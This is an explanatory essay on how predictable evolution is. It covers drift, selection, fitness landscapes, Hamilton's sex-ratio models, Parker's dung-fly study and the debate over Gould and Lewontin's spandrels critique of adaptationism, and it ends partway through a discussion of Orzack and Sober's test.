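# Contingency and convergence in evolution, and how far natural selection lets us predict outcomes

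## Selection, drift, convergence and contingency

Biologists and philosophers have long disputed how repeatable evolution is. If the same ancestors started again in the same surroundings, their descendants might turn out much like the organisms alive today, or small accidents along the way might make them quite different. In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared such a rerun to replaying a tape, and he expected a different living world each time.

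American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017) describes two extremes in how far evolution can be predicted. If accidents dominate, biologists can explain an outcome afterwards but could not have foreseen it. If accidents hardly matter, someone who knew the starting population and its environment could in principle calculate the result. There is ample evidence for both chance events and repeated outcomes, so the open problem, according to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, a study of fishes from extreme habitats, is to predict the circumstances in which evolution repeats itself. Natural selection makes such prediction conceivable because it favours some variants over others for reasons that biologists can often state in advance. How much it helps them predict an outcome depends on how much of that outcome is due to selection rather than other processes.

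### The four processes

*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reduces evolutionary change to mutation, recombination, natural selection and genetic drift. Mutation alters the genetic sequence. Recombination puts existing sequences into new combinations, as in sexual reproduction. These two processes supply the variation, and selection and drift govern which variants persist.

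Natural selection is change in a population that happens because heritable variants differ systematically in survival and reproduction. McConwell and Currie's *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency* gives the usual conditions in simplified form: individuals differ from one another, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents. A variant's fitness is its expected reproductive success in a given environment, not its actual success, so lightning can kill the best-adapted animal in a herd without making it any less fit.

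Genetic drift is random change in the frequency of variants, and is strongest in small populations. In the standard model, each new generation draws its gene copies at random from the previous one. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, gives the variance of the change in a variant's frequency over one generation as p(1 − p)/2n, where p is the variant's current frequency and n is the number of individuals, each carrying two gene copies. If half the gene copies in a population of 50 are of one variant, its frequency will typically move by about five percentage points in a generation through sampling alone, compared with half a percentage point in a population of 5,000.

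Of the four processes, only selection is not random. In Blount and colleagues' account, a random event can still have a cause. A particular photon of ultraviolet light may cause a particular mutation, but nobody could predict that it would strike, or build a workable theory from such details. Mutations are random in the sense that they do not arise because an organism needs them, though some are more likely than others. Selection is deterministic only in the sense that it pushes systematically. A harmful mutation can still take over a small population by drift, and a beneficial one can disappear from a large population.

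### How far selection moves a trait

For traits that vary by degrees, such as height, plant and animal breeders have a simple forecasting rule, the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the difference between a trait's average among the individuals that become parents and its average in the whole population before selection. Heritability is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences that parents reliably pass on. The response is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

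Suppose the plants in a field average 100 centimetres in height and those that reproduce average 110. The selection differential is then 10 centimetres. If heritability is 0.4, the response is 4 centimetres, so the next generation should average 104 in the same growing conditions. If the tall plants owed their height entirely to better soil, heritability would be zero and the next generation would be no taller, however strong the selection.

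The equation is useful largely because it requires no knowledge of the genes involved, but it is suited only to short-term predictions. Heritability is specific to a population and its environment, and selection changes it by using up the variation on which it acts. Five generations of the same regime would add 20 centimetres only if heritability and the strength of selection both stayed constant. Over longer periods, adaptation increasingly depends on new mutations, which gives chance a greater influence. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, cites experiments with yeast and fruit flies in which evolution from existing variation was more repeatable than evolution from new mutations.

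### The fate of a new mutation

A new mutation begins as a single copy, and at that stage chance affects its survival more than selection does. In a large population of constant size, individuals leave one offspring on average. If carriers of the new mutation leave an average of 1 + s, an advantage of 10% means s = 0.10. The statistician R. A. Fisher, whose 1922 treatment Charlesworth reconstructs, assumed that the number of offspring varies around this average in a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results from many independent chances of small probability. The first carrier then leaves no offspring with probability e^−(1+s), which is 0.333 for a 10% advantage, so about a third of such mutations disappear within one generation.

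J. B. S. Haldane later worked out the chance of eventual loss. For the mutation to die out, the line founded by every one of the first carrier's offspring must die out too. If P is the probability that a line founded by one copy survives for good, this reasoning gives

1 − P = e^−(1+s)P

When s is small, P is small as well, and expanding the right-hand side leaves sP ≈ P²/2, or

P ≈ 2s

Chance eliminates about 98% of mutations with a 1% advantage before they spread through the population. Charlesworth notes that even with a 10% advantage, roughly 80% are lost.

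The 2s rule is an approximation that works best when s is small. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* simulated the introduction of a single favourable variant into a population of 250,000, with 200,000 runs for each value of s. The results followed 2s closely when s was small and fell below it as s grew. Some shortfall was inevitable, because a probability cannot exceed one. The rule also assumes that offspring number varies no more than it would under a Poisson distribution. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general form, which divides 2s by the variance in offspring number. If a few individuals produce most of the young, so that the variance is 4 instead of 1, a mutation with a 1% advantage succeeds only about once in 200 attempts.

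Populations can still adapt, because a beneficial mutation that is lost can arise again. If a mutation with a 1% advantage keeps arising, about one occurrence in fifty will become established. A huge population of microbes may produce fifty occurrences quickly. A small population of large animals may take a very long time, and another useful mutation may become established first. Charlesworth concludes that populations under the same selection pressure may adapt through changes at different sites or in different genes, because chance determines which beneficial mutation spreads. Human resistance to malaria, for example, rests on several independent genetic changes.

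### Fitness landscapes and epistasis

How mutations combine determines whether it matters which one succeeds first. Biologists picture this with a fitness landscape, a map of genotypes in which neighbouring points differ by one mutation and height represents fitness. Selection tends to push a population uphill, while mutation and drift scatter it. On a smooth landscape with a single peak, every uphill route ends at that peak. A rugged landscape has several peaks, and a population may climb one that is not the highest.

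Ruggedness comes from epistasis, which means that a mutation's effect depends on the other mutations already present. Two mutations, A and B, are enough to show this, using the invented fitness values below.

| Genotype | Smooth landscape | Rugged landscape |
|---|---|---|
| Neither mutation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A only | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| B only | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| A and B | 1.07 | 0.98 |

On the smooth landscape, A adds 0.04 whether or not B is present, and the population ends up with both mutations regardless of the order in which they arise. On the rugged landscape, A is beneficial alone but harmful when B is present. A population that acquires B first cannot reach the higher peak, A alone, without passing through a genotype less fit than its current one. If the two mutations arise equally often, and rarely enough that one spreads before the other appears, then by the 2s rule A will spread first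 in about four runs out of seven and B in about three. The result differs from run to run even though selection acts at full strength in all of them.

Real fitness landscapes have far more than two dimensions, so nobody can draw one in full. Blount and colleagues also point out that environmental change can raise or lower peaks, and that the usual picture leaves out development, the process by which a genotype produces a body. In complex organisms, development can make some variants easy to produce and others unavailable.

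### Convergence

Evidence that selection can override differences in history comes mostly from convergence, the independent evolution of similar features in separate lineages. Dolphins descend from land mammals and the extinct ichthyosaurs were reptiles, yet both evolved the streamlined body that many fishes have. Biologists often call convergence parallel evolution when the lineages began alike. Sticklebacks, for example, are small fishes that have repeatedly lost much of the pelvis. Orgogozo describes a survey of 13 populations with a reduced pelvis. Nine carried independent deletions affecting the same short stretch of DNA, which switches on a gene in the developing pelvis. The other four had no deletion there.

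Blount and colleagues find the boundary between parallel and convergent cases too blurred to keep and call them all convergence, whereas Stern (2013), in *The genetic causes of convergent evolution*, reserves "parallel evolution" for similar or identical mutations in independent lineages. The distinction bears on interpretation because close relatives share genes and ways of developing, so they may arrive at the same solution partly because few others are open to them. Convergence between distant relatives is stronger evidence of selection, though even then biologists usually infer the selective pressure after seeing the similarity. Selection for camouflage seems to explain why animals in snowy places are white, but the snow flea lives on the surface of snow and is dark. Orgogozo suggests that it may gain from absorbing sunlight and have no predators to hide from.

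### Two senses of contingency

An outcome is historically contingent if it depends on earlier events that could have gone differently. In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty found two distinct ideas in Gould's use of the word "contingency".

One sense of contingency is unpredictability, meaning that identical populations in identical environments can evolve to different outcomes. The population on the rugged landscape above is contingent in this sense. Beatty attributes the effect to random mutation and the order in which mutations arise. The outcomes still have causes that biologists can explain, but selection in a given environment is not enough to guarantee one outcome over another. McConwell and Currie caution that people also call an outcome unpredictable when they lack information about it or think the laws of physics leave it open, but Beatty's claim doesn't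 depend on either.

The other idea is causal dependence, meaning that a different starting point would have led to a different outcome. Beatty contrasts this with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim and carries no trace of where it began. Whales do carry such a trace. Like fishes, they have no legs and would have little use for them, but they descend from four-legged animals and still have a rudimentary pelvis. Their ancestry constrained selection by limiting the variation available to it.

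An outcome can depend causally on its starting point and still be predictable. If every rerun from the whales' land-dwelling ancestors produced exactly the same whales, the outcome would depend heavily on those ancestors but would be perfectly repeatable. To deal with causal dependence, a forecaster needs to know more about the ancestor, which research can sometimes make possible. Unpredictability limits the forecast however well anyone knows the ancestor, and leaves at best a set of probabilities.

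Scholars disagree about whether Gould chiefly meant a replay of life from identical conditions or from slightly altered ones. Blount and colleagues note that he first describes identical conditions and later asks what slight changes at the outset would have done. They read a number of passages as suggesting that he had the altered start more in mind. Beatty, in the later essay *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*, prefers the version with identical starts, arguing that the altered version never explains where the initial difference came from.

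Eric Cyr Desjardins (2009), in *Historicity in biology*, combines the two ideas, holding that a historical process must have more than one possible outcome and that its outcome must depend causally on the past. Desjardins also distinguishes dependence on initial conditions from path dependence. Ereshefsky (2014), in *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency*, illustrates the distinction with a victim of the Chernobyl disaster, whose chance of dying from radiation depends largely on the initial dose. In a path-dependent process, later events and their order also change the probabilities. Evolution fits this description, because mutation and drift give even identical populations different histories, and epistasis lets those histories affect what can happen next. Sensitivity to history is therefore a matter of degree, and it can change as a lineage evolves, because a mutation may rule out an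 outcome or make it almost certain.

### Levels of description

A claim that evolution repeats itself needs to specify what is being compared, because the answer can differ for overall fitness, a trait, a gene or an exact mutation. Orgogozo reports an experiment in which eight yeast populations grew for about 200 generations in a medium poor in sulfate, a nutrient they need. Evolution repeated itself at the level of fitness, which rose by at least 50% in all eight populations. It also repeated itself at the level of the gene. The researchers sequenced two clones from each population, and all 16 had changes in *SUL1*, which encodes a protein that carries sulfate into the cell. In 15 of the clones, the change was a duplication of the gene.

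The exact mutations differed between clones. The number of copies of *SUL1* ranged from two to 16, the duplicated stretch of DNA ranged from 2,500 to more than 40,000 bases, and its end points were different in every clone with a duplication. A biologist who knew the function of *SUL1* might have predicted that the gene would be duplicated, but nobody could have predicted where the duplicated stretch would begin and end.

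This experiment was unusually repeatable at the genetic level. In the laboratory studies that Blount and colleagues reviewed, populations generally diverged least in fitness, more in traits and most in genes. Populations that perform equally well in the environment where they evolved often perform unequally in other environments, so equally fit populations can still differ in ways that matter in practice.

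## Optimality models before 1979: predicting traits from selection

The breeder's equation predicts how much a trait will change in one generation. From the 1960s, a growing number of biologists tried to predict the value at which a trait would eventually stop changing under selection. They could often do so without tracking individual genes, provided that selection outweighed the other influences on the trait. Biologists already disagreed about how often it did.

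### Fisher and Wright

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* finds both sides of this disagreement in the nineteenth century but credits R. A. Fisher and the American geneticist Sewall Wright with its classic statements. In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), Fisher treated selection as the only important influence on how traits evolve. He had in mind large populations, where selection can act on very small differences.

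Wright gave larger roles to drift and to interactions between genes. He thought that a species often consists of small, partly isolated groups. On the fitness landscape, an image he introduced in 1932, drift can carry one of these groups down from a low peak and bring it within reach of a higher one. Selection alone could not do this.

If Fisher was right, biologists can predict roughly where a trait will end up from what selection favours, whereas if Wright was right, they also need to know which combinations of genes the population happened to reach. Land snails became a standard case because their shells vary visibly. In the 1950s, Arthur Cain and Philip Sheppard explained the differences between colonies by selection, while Maxime Lamotte gave chance a larger role.

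### The parts of an optimality model

An optimality model calculates which of several possible traits would bring the greatest reproductive success. In a model of how many eggs a bird will lay, for example, the possible strategies are clutches of different sizes, and the quantity to maximise is the number of chicks that survive. The model also needs a trade-off, which here is that parents with more chicks can bring less food to each. Without a trade-off, the best strategy would be to lay as many eggs as possible.

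Suppose a lone chick has a 90% chance of survival, and each additional chick lowers the chance for every chick in the brood by ten percentage points. On average, 2.4 chicks survive from a brood of four, 2.5 from a brood of five and 2.4 from a brood of six. The predicted optimum is therefore five, which a biologist can compare with the number of eggs in real nests. If the birds usually lay four, the model may have left something out, such as a reduction in the parents' own survival when they raise a large brood.

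In this example, the best clutch size for one bird does not depend on what other birds do. For many traits, though, the best value depends on what others do, so the modeller has to look for a strategy that does well when others use it too.

### Hamilton's sex ratios

The share of sons among a mother's offspring is a trait of this kind. Fisher explained why most species produce the two sexes in roughly equal numbers. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so when males are scarce, the average male leaves more offspring than the average female. Parents that tend to have sons then have more grandchildren, and sons become more common until the sexes are equally common and the advantage disappears. The same reasoning applies when females are scarce.

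This even sex ratio is hard to explain as a benefit to the species. In *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications* (2021), the zoologist Geoff Parker recalls telling students in 1969 that a population could reproduce faster if it produced more females.

Hamilton (1967) saw that Fisher's argument assumes competition for mates across the whole population. In many parasitic wasps, mothers lay their eggs in or on another insect, and the young mate with one another where they grew up. Only the mated daughters then leave to find new hosts. If a mother produces many sons, they therefore compete largely with each other for mates.

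Suppose that n mothers share a patch and have broods of equal size. One of them makes a share x of her offspring sons, and each of the others makes a share y. If brood size counts as one unit, her daughters number 1 − x. Her sons obtain a fraction x/(x + (n − 1)y) of the matings, and there are n − x − (n − 1)y females on the patch to mate with. Adding her daughters to her sons' matings gives

fitness = 1 − 2x + nx/(x + (n − 1)y)

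The last term grows more and more slowly as x rises, because each extra son takes more of his matings from his brothers. To find the stable share, differentiate with respect to x and set the slope to zero where the mother does the same as everyone else, so that x = y:

−2 + (n − 1)/(nx) = 0, and therefore x = (n − 1)/2n

When there are two mothers, one quarter of each mother's offspring should be sons, and when there are five, two-fifths should be. As the number of mothers grows, the share approaches Fisher's one half. For a lone mother the formula gives zero, which in practice means she should produce just enough sons to fertilise her daughters.

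Hamilton also set out the payoffs when two mothers share a patch. Some of them appear below, rounded to two decimal places.

| Other mother's share of sons | Fitness with no sons | Fitness with 1/4 sons | Fitness with 1/2 sons | Fitness with 3/4 sons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 3/4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If the other mother produces one quarter sons, the best reply is also one quarter. The pair would be more productive if both had barely any sons, which would give each mother a fitness of about 2. But either could then gain by producing a few more sons, who would win most of the matings. Hamilton therefore called the predicted ratio "unbeatable" rather than optimal. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a more general term, the evolutionarily stable strategy, for a strategy that no rare alternative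 can displace once nearly everyone uses it.

The prediction also depends on which genes control the trait. Where males carry a Y chromosome, they pass it only to their sons, so a mutant Y spreads if it causes its bearer to father only sons. Hamilton calculated that if one male in a thousand carried such a mutation, mating was random and each female had only two offspring, the expected number of females would be below one by the fifteenth generation. Selection would keep favouring the mutation until the population went extinct.

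### How well the insects fit

The broad pattern agreed with the theory. Hamilton listed more than two dozen kinds of insects and mites in which brothers usually mate with sisters and females greatly outnumber males. A typical brood of the mite *Acarophenax tribolii* has one male among about fifteen young, and he usually mates and dies inside the mother before birth.

Related bark beetles differ in both their mating habits and their sex ratios. In *Poecilips gedeanus*, which inbreeds, 18 broods contained only 21 males among 196 beetles. In the related *Carposinus perakensis*, the sexes probably mate after leaving the place where they grew up, and 26 of 58 young adults were male. Other bark beetles outbreed but have males that mate with several females each. Their broods are still about half male, although many males seem to die without finding a mate. If sex ratios evolved for the good of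 the species, these broods should contain fewer males.

The evidence was weaker for exact values. Females of the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, which lays its eggs in fly pupae, laid about 20% male eggs in control conditions, but 59% when they found signs of an earlier wasp's eggs and had other wasps walking over the host. The entomologist H. G. Wylie had designed the experiment so that the better survival of male larvae in crowded hosts could not explain the increase. The increase fits the prediction that more mothers on a host should mean more sons, but 59% is above the formula's maximum of one half. Hamilton claimed agreement in direction only, and noted that Wylie's wasps were not fresh from the wild.

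Real wasps also arrive at different times. Hamilton worked out a version in which a second mother finds the host with probability p and can tell that another has been there. The predicted proportion of sons is p²/(1 + p)² for the first mother and p/(1 + p)² for the second. If one host in five receives a second visit, these proportions are about 3% and 14%. Both are well below one quarter, although no host has more than two mothers. This version still left out extra deaths in crowded hosts and differences in the number of eggs laid.

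The inheritance of sex causes a smaller discrepancy. Male wasps develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of chromosomes. When Hamilton simulated this system for two mothers, the unbeatable share of sons lay between 0.205 and 0.215 instead of at 0.25, and he could not say why. Taylor and Bulmer (1980), in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio*, later derived the equilibrium separately for species with this system and for those in which both sexes have two sets of chromosomes. Inbreeding raises a mother's genetic share in her daughters but not in her sons, who have no father. With this effect included, the equilibrium share of sons for n mothers is (n − 1)(2n − 1)/[n(4n − 1)], which is 3/14, or about 0.214, for two mothers.

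A population can also settle away from the predicted value when it lacks the necessary variants. In one of Hamilton's simulations, the three available genotypes produced 40%, 25% and 10% sons, and the population settled at 17.5%. The calculated best strategy was the same, but selection could act only on those three genotypes.

### Parker's dung flies

Parker's study of the yellow dung fly produced a prediction measured in minutes. Males gather around fresh cattle dung to intercept females that come to lay eggs. After mating, the male stays on the female's back and guards her while she lays, because another male that mates with her will displace much of his sperm.

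To measure what a male gains from a longer mating, Parker irradiated some males so that the eggs they fertilised would not hatch, then counted the unhatched eggs to work out how many each male had fertilised. The last male to mate fertilised about 80% of the eggs on average. His share rose with the length of the mating, quickly at first and then more slowly. Parker weighed this gain against the time a male needs to find and guard another female, which he estimated from field observations.

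The model assumes that selection maximises eggs fertilised per minute. If a mating of t minutes brings G(t) eggs, and searching and guarding take T minutes, the male's rate of gain is G(t)/(T + t). The rate is highest when

G′(t) = G(t)/(T + t)

The left side is the gain from one more minute with the present female, and the right side is the male's average return over the whole cycle. He should leave when the gain falls to that average. If females are harder to find, T is larger and the average return is lower, so he should stay longer.

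Simmons, Parker and Hosken (2020), in *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly*, report a predicted time of 42 minutes and an observed average of about 36. An error of about a sixth is small for a behaviour that might have lasted two minutes or three hours. A few minutes either way also make little difference to the rate of gain near the optimum, so selection for the exact value is weak. *Thirty Years of the Biology of Spermatozoa* likewise describes the prediction as close to what happened in the field. But selection was only the last step of the reasoning, and Parker first had to measure the gains and costs in the flies themselves.

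Later work tested whether the explanation could account for differences between males. Small males transfer sperm more slowly and take longer to obtain another female, so they should mate for longer, and they do. An early model assumed that incoming sperm directly pushed out a rival's sperm, and it predicted mating times that were much too long for the smallest males. Tissue studies and isotope labelling then showed that sperm first enter another chamber, from which the female's movements carry them into storage. Simmons and colleagues report that a model with this indirect route predicted times close to those observed for males of all sizes.

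### When such predictions succeed

In these cases biologists could list the options in advance, as proportions of sons or minutes spent mating. Selection on the trait was strong, because it directly affected the number of grandchildren or fertilised eggs, and the relevant conditions recurred in every generation. Selection also had only to adjust a trait that already existed. A wasp mother, for example, can already choose the sex of an egg by fertilising it or not. No one could have used Hamilton's formula to predict that this ability would evolve.

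Both models also predicted the value of a trait only under present conditions, not in the distant future. More time can help a population reach an optimum, because new mutations may supply missing variants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this requires the right mutations to appear at the right time and the ecology to stay stable, and that how often these conditions hold is an empirical question.

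In 1959, the philosopher Michael Scriven used evolution to challenge the view, then held by many philosophers, that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. On that view, anyone able to explain an event could have predicted it from the same facts and laws. But fitness depends on the environment, and biologists usually cannot foresee how the environment will change. If a plain floods, they can explain afterwards why the animals that could swim survived, even though they could not have predicted the flood.

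Scriven's argument counts against unconditional forecasts, which require knowledge of future environments as well as of selection, but not against conditional predictions. Hamilton could predict what two wasps sharing a host should do without foreseeing how many would share one. The argument also does not make prediction irrelevant to explanation. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, Douglas rejects the old claim that the two are symmetrical but argues that explanations should help people generate new predictions. Hamilton's explanation of female-biased broods does this, since it implies that the bias should weaken as more mothers share a patch.

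By the late 1970s, critics had a different complaint about optimality models, that users could rescue any model by changing its assumptions. Maynard Smith replied in a 1978 review, *Optimization Theory in Evolution*, that modellers assume nature optimises and test more specific hypotheses about the strategies available, the quantity maximised and the way the trait is inherited. When a prediction fails, he argued, they should reconsider those hypotheses.

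Maynard Smith admitted that the search for functions could turn into a contest of ingenuity. The dung-fly research avoided this because tissue studies and isotope labelling supported the revised route for the sperm, independently of its better fit to mating times. But if no failed prediction can count against the assumption that selection optimises, successful predictions lend that assumption little support. Biologists then need other tests to find out how often selection prevails over drift and constraint, and philosophers later tried to formalise such tests.

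## The 1979 spandrels paper and the dispute over adaptationism

Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin made the best-known version of the complaint that biologists could rescue any optimality model. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), they attacked what they called the adaptationist programme, the practice of explaining nearly every feature of an organism as something selection shaped for its present use. They agreed that selection was the most important mechanism of evolution, but charged that many biologists admitted other causes in principle and then ignored them when studying actual organisms. If they were right, published studies would make selection look like a better guide to evolutionary outcomes than it is.

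### The spandrel analogy

The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at right angles, they leave a triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. Each of the four spandrels contains a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man below him pouring water from a pitcher into the narrowing space at his feet. A dome on rounded arches always leaves such spaces, and the artists made good use of them. The design fits so well, though, that a visitor might suppose the architects had arranged the arches to make room for it.

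Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists often confused a feature's present use with the reason it exists. They compared this reasoning to that of Dr Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that noses exist to carry spectacles. One of their examples was a museum label suggesting that *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs to get up after lying down. Perhaps it did, but its ancestors had longer front legs, and this use would not explain why the legs shrank. Gould and Lewontin suspected that the shrinking was a side effect of the growth changes that enlarged the head and hind legs. Biologists could test that idea by measuring how body parts change in proportion to one another.

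### The charge of storytelling

According to Gould and Lewontin, the adaptationist programme starts by dividing an organism into traits and explaining each as the best design for some function. This division can be misleading. The human chin, for example, looks like a separate trait, but it results from the interaction of two growth regions in the jaw and may have no function of its own.

If a trait falls short of the best design, the biologist explains the shortfall as a trade-off, in which improving one part would harm another. Trade-offs are real, as in the example of the bird that cannot feed a larger brood. But if biologists accept no other limit, they will treat every flaw in a part as evidence that the whole is well designed.

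Gould and Lewontin criticized biologists for replacing each failed adaptive explanation with another. For example, some clams and brachiopods have shells that meet in a zigzag line. Biologists once thought that the zigzag strengthened the shell, and later that it worked as a sieve to keep out large particles. Gould and Lewontin accepted that the sieve explanation might be right, but asked why the next explanation always had to be adaptive too. Sometimes biologists assumed that an adaptive explanation existed without having a specific one. Two researchers expected genetic variation in deep-sea animals to depend on how stable the environment was. When they found no such pattern, they concluded that different groups must have different adaptive strategies.

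Gould and Lewontin's most detailed example concerned mountain bluebirds. In 1976 David Barash placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. At first the returning males were aggressive towards both the stuffed bird and their own mates. Their aggression then declined, and Barash inferred that males guard against infidelity while another male could still father the chicks. But the males might have become less aggressive because they recognised the stuffed bird. Showing it to other males for the first time after egg-laying would have distinguished between the two explanations.

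Another team repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds and found that males never attacked their mates. The team suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in this species, so a male that lost his mate would struggle to find another, and concluded that both results agreed with evolutionary theory. This explanation could be correct, but until someone measures how scarce females are, it gives no basis for predicting whether males of a third species would attack their mates.

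### The alternatives to adaptation

Gould and Lewontin listed several ways a feature could arise without selection having shaped it for its present use. One was genetic drift, which can make a less fit variant universal. If N is the population size and s is the strength of selection, this rarely happens when Ns is large but often happens when Ns is about one or smaller. When many genes influence a trait, selection on each gene may be weak even though the trait matters a great deal.

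A feature may also change because its growth is linked to that of another feature. The biologist Russell Lande used results from breeding experiments on mice to show that selection for body size alone also changes brain size, in proportion to body size raised to the power 0.35. A 10% increase in body size thus brings an increase of about 3.4% in brain size. Among adults of the same warm-blooded species, the exponent is typically 0.2 to 0.4, so differences in their brain size may not need to be explained by any advantage of a particular brain size.

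Development can limit the available forms more severely. Changes to an early embryo are risky because later stages build on it and errors accumulate. The way a body grows can also produce features that have no function at first. The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher studied a pattern of slanting lines that recurs in the ridges, colours and internal structure of mollusc shells. Some clams have the coloured version even though they live buried in sediment, where nothing can see it. In the clam *Corculum cardissa*, however, this by-product of growth has become useful, as the spandrels did, because it forms translucent windows that let light reach algae living inside the animal.

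Selection can also favor several solutions equally. *Cerion* land snails on windy, rocky coasts in the West Indies almost always have white, thick, squat shells. A growing snail has at least two ways to produce a white shell, two to produce a thick one and three to produce a squat one, and all 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas. Selection explains why the shells are white, thick and squat, but probably not why snails on different islands produce them in different ways.

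Natural selection does not always make a population better adapted to its surroundings, as Lewontin had already argued in *Adaptation* (1978). If a mutation doubles the number of eggs each female lays while the food supply stays the same, the mutation will spread, but no more young will survive than before. If the extra young attract predators, the population may even shrink.

Only some of these alternatives make evolution harder to predict. Someone who knows how brain size depends on body size can forecast both. A known limit on development can make a forecast easier by ruling out some outcomes. Drift and multiple solutions are more serious obstacles, because they leave the outcome uncertain even when a biologist knows exactly what selection favours.

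### The replies

Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, accepted much of the criticism but blamed careless practice rather than the programme itself. On dividing organisms into traits, Mayr agreed that selection favours whole individuals and that searching for a function in every small part would be absurd, but doubted that most biologists did this. Mayr thought a single trait was still sometimes the right thing to study. For example, biologists can compare the beak sizes of Darwin's finches with the seeds the birds eat and the competitors they face.

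Mayr also defended replacing failed explanations with new ones, which is normal in every science. Researchers studying how birds navigate, for example, had tested the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn. The comparison is only partly convincing, because migrating birds clearly find their way somehow, whereas biologists often do not know whether a feature has a function at all.

In *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, a reply that parodied the style of the spandrels paper, Queller (1995) argued that adaptive stories are hypotheses and that testing them takes time. He conceded that in the 1970s sociobiology, the evolutionary study of social behaviour, had produced such hypotheses faster than anyone tested them.

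Mayr also argued that biologists should turn to chance only after selective explanations have failed, because they can show that selection would favour a feature but can probably never prove that it arose by chance. But a useful feature may have begun as a by-product, as the clam's windows seem to have done. Biologists can also derive predictions from non-selective explanations, as Lande's work on mice shows.

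Mayr's best case was a study of fleas. The entomologist Robert Traub found that unrelated fleas living on the same kinds of mammals or birds often had similar bristles and spines, apparently because each kind of hair or plumage requires a particular grip. The association was so close that a specialist could correctly describe features of the host from an unfamiliar flea. Each new species therefore tested the explanation. The repeat of the bluebird experiment could have tested Barash's explanation in the same way if the researchers had let the result count against it.

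The replies differed over limits on selection other than trade-offs. Mayr listed several, such as the external skeleton acquired by the ancestor of insects and crabs, which meant that its descendants had to moult and could not grow beyond a certain size. He also wrote that almost all evolutionists had underestimated chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parker and Maynard Smith's 1990 defence of optimality models was more confident that new mutations would eventually allow selection to overcome such limits. Defenders of these models also tend to treat the remaining constraints as background conditions within which selection produces the best available trait, whereas Gould and Lewontin treated constraints as rival explanations. This difference is partly about how to divide up causes, but on either view a forecast will fail if it leaves out a constraint that rules out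 the predicted trait.

Mayr thought it unfair to compare adaptationists with Pangloss, because selection requires an organism only to do better than its competitors, not to be perfect. Queller went further and argued that Pangloss reasons like the critics of adaptationism. In *Candide*, Pangloss explains his venereal disease as an unavoidable result of the voyage that brought chocolate to Europe, which makes the disease a by-product rather than something good in itself. Gould and Lewontin had used the same passage to mock explanations that appeal to trade-offs.

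Defenders also argued that adaptationist questions had led to discoveries. Asking why veins have valves helped William Harvey discover that blood circulates, and Mayr credited similar questions with much of the progress of physiology. Queller noted that the study of body plans, which Gould and Lewontin recommended, had not produced discoveries at a comparable rate. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that adaptationist thinking is central and indispensable to evolutionary biology. He added that biologists who thought they had found bad design had repeatedly underestimated what selection had achieved. But the success of these questions does not show how often selection determines the outcome of evolution.

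### Three kinds of adaptationism

In *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, Godfrey-Smith (2001) argued that the dispute had conflated three separate views. Empirical adaptationism holds that selection is the most powerful cause of evolution and faces few constraints, so that biologists can largely predict and explain outcomes from selection alone. Explanatory adaptationism holds that the apparent design of organisms is the central problem of biology and that selection solves it. Methodological adaptationism is the advice that researchers should look for good design when they study organisms.

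None of these views implies another. If selection accounted for only 1% of genetic change, but that 1% produced every eye and wing, explanatory adaptationism could be true and empirical adaptationism false. Godfrey-Smith suggests that the biologist Richard Dawkins usually holds this combination, though both Dawkins and Dennett sometimes make the stronger claim. The methodological advice might also be sound even if constraints were common, because a trait's departure from the calculated optimum can help a researcher discover one.

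Only empirical adaptationism would justify forecasting an outcome from selection alone. Even if selection explains every eye that exists, a particular eyeless lineage may not evolve one. Harvey's success with the valves doesn't justify such a forecast either, because it supports a way of investigating organs that already exist. Godfrey-Smith allows that a long record of success for the method would give some support to the empirical claim. But biologists would need to count the failures too, and these are hard to recognise when a failed adaptive explanation can be replaced with another plausible one.

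Godfrey-Smith was also wary of Dennett's claim that biologists have no alternative. Immanuel Kant had made a similar claim in 1790, when he called it absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain a blade of grass by natural laws, without appealing to design. Darwin proved him wrong within seventy years.

### Orzack and Sober's test

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober had already proposed a way to test the empirical claim. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, distinguished three statements about a trait:

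| Statement | What it means for prediction |
|---|---|
| Selection played some role | A model may be accurate even if it ignores selection |
| Selection was an important cause | A model that ignores selection will be less accurate |
| Selection is a sufficient explanation, and the trait is locally optimal | A model with selection alone is accurate enough |

A trait is locally optimal if it gives higher fitness than the alternatives open to the population. An elephant that could fly away from predators might do better than any real elephant, but flight is not open to elephants, so its absence does not count against local optimality. Orzack and Sober defined adaptationism as the claim that the last statement in the table is true of most traits above the level of molecules.

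Natural selection can be important in the evolution of a trait without being able to give every individual the best form of it. For example, individuals with two different versions of a gene may be the fittest. When two of them mate, on average only half of their offspring inherit both versions, and the other half are less fit.

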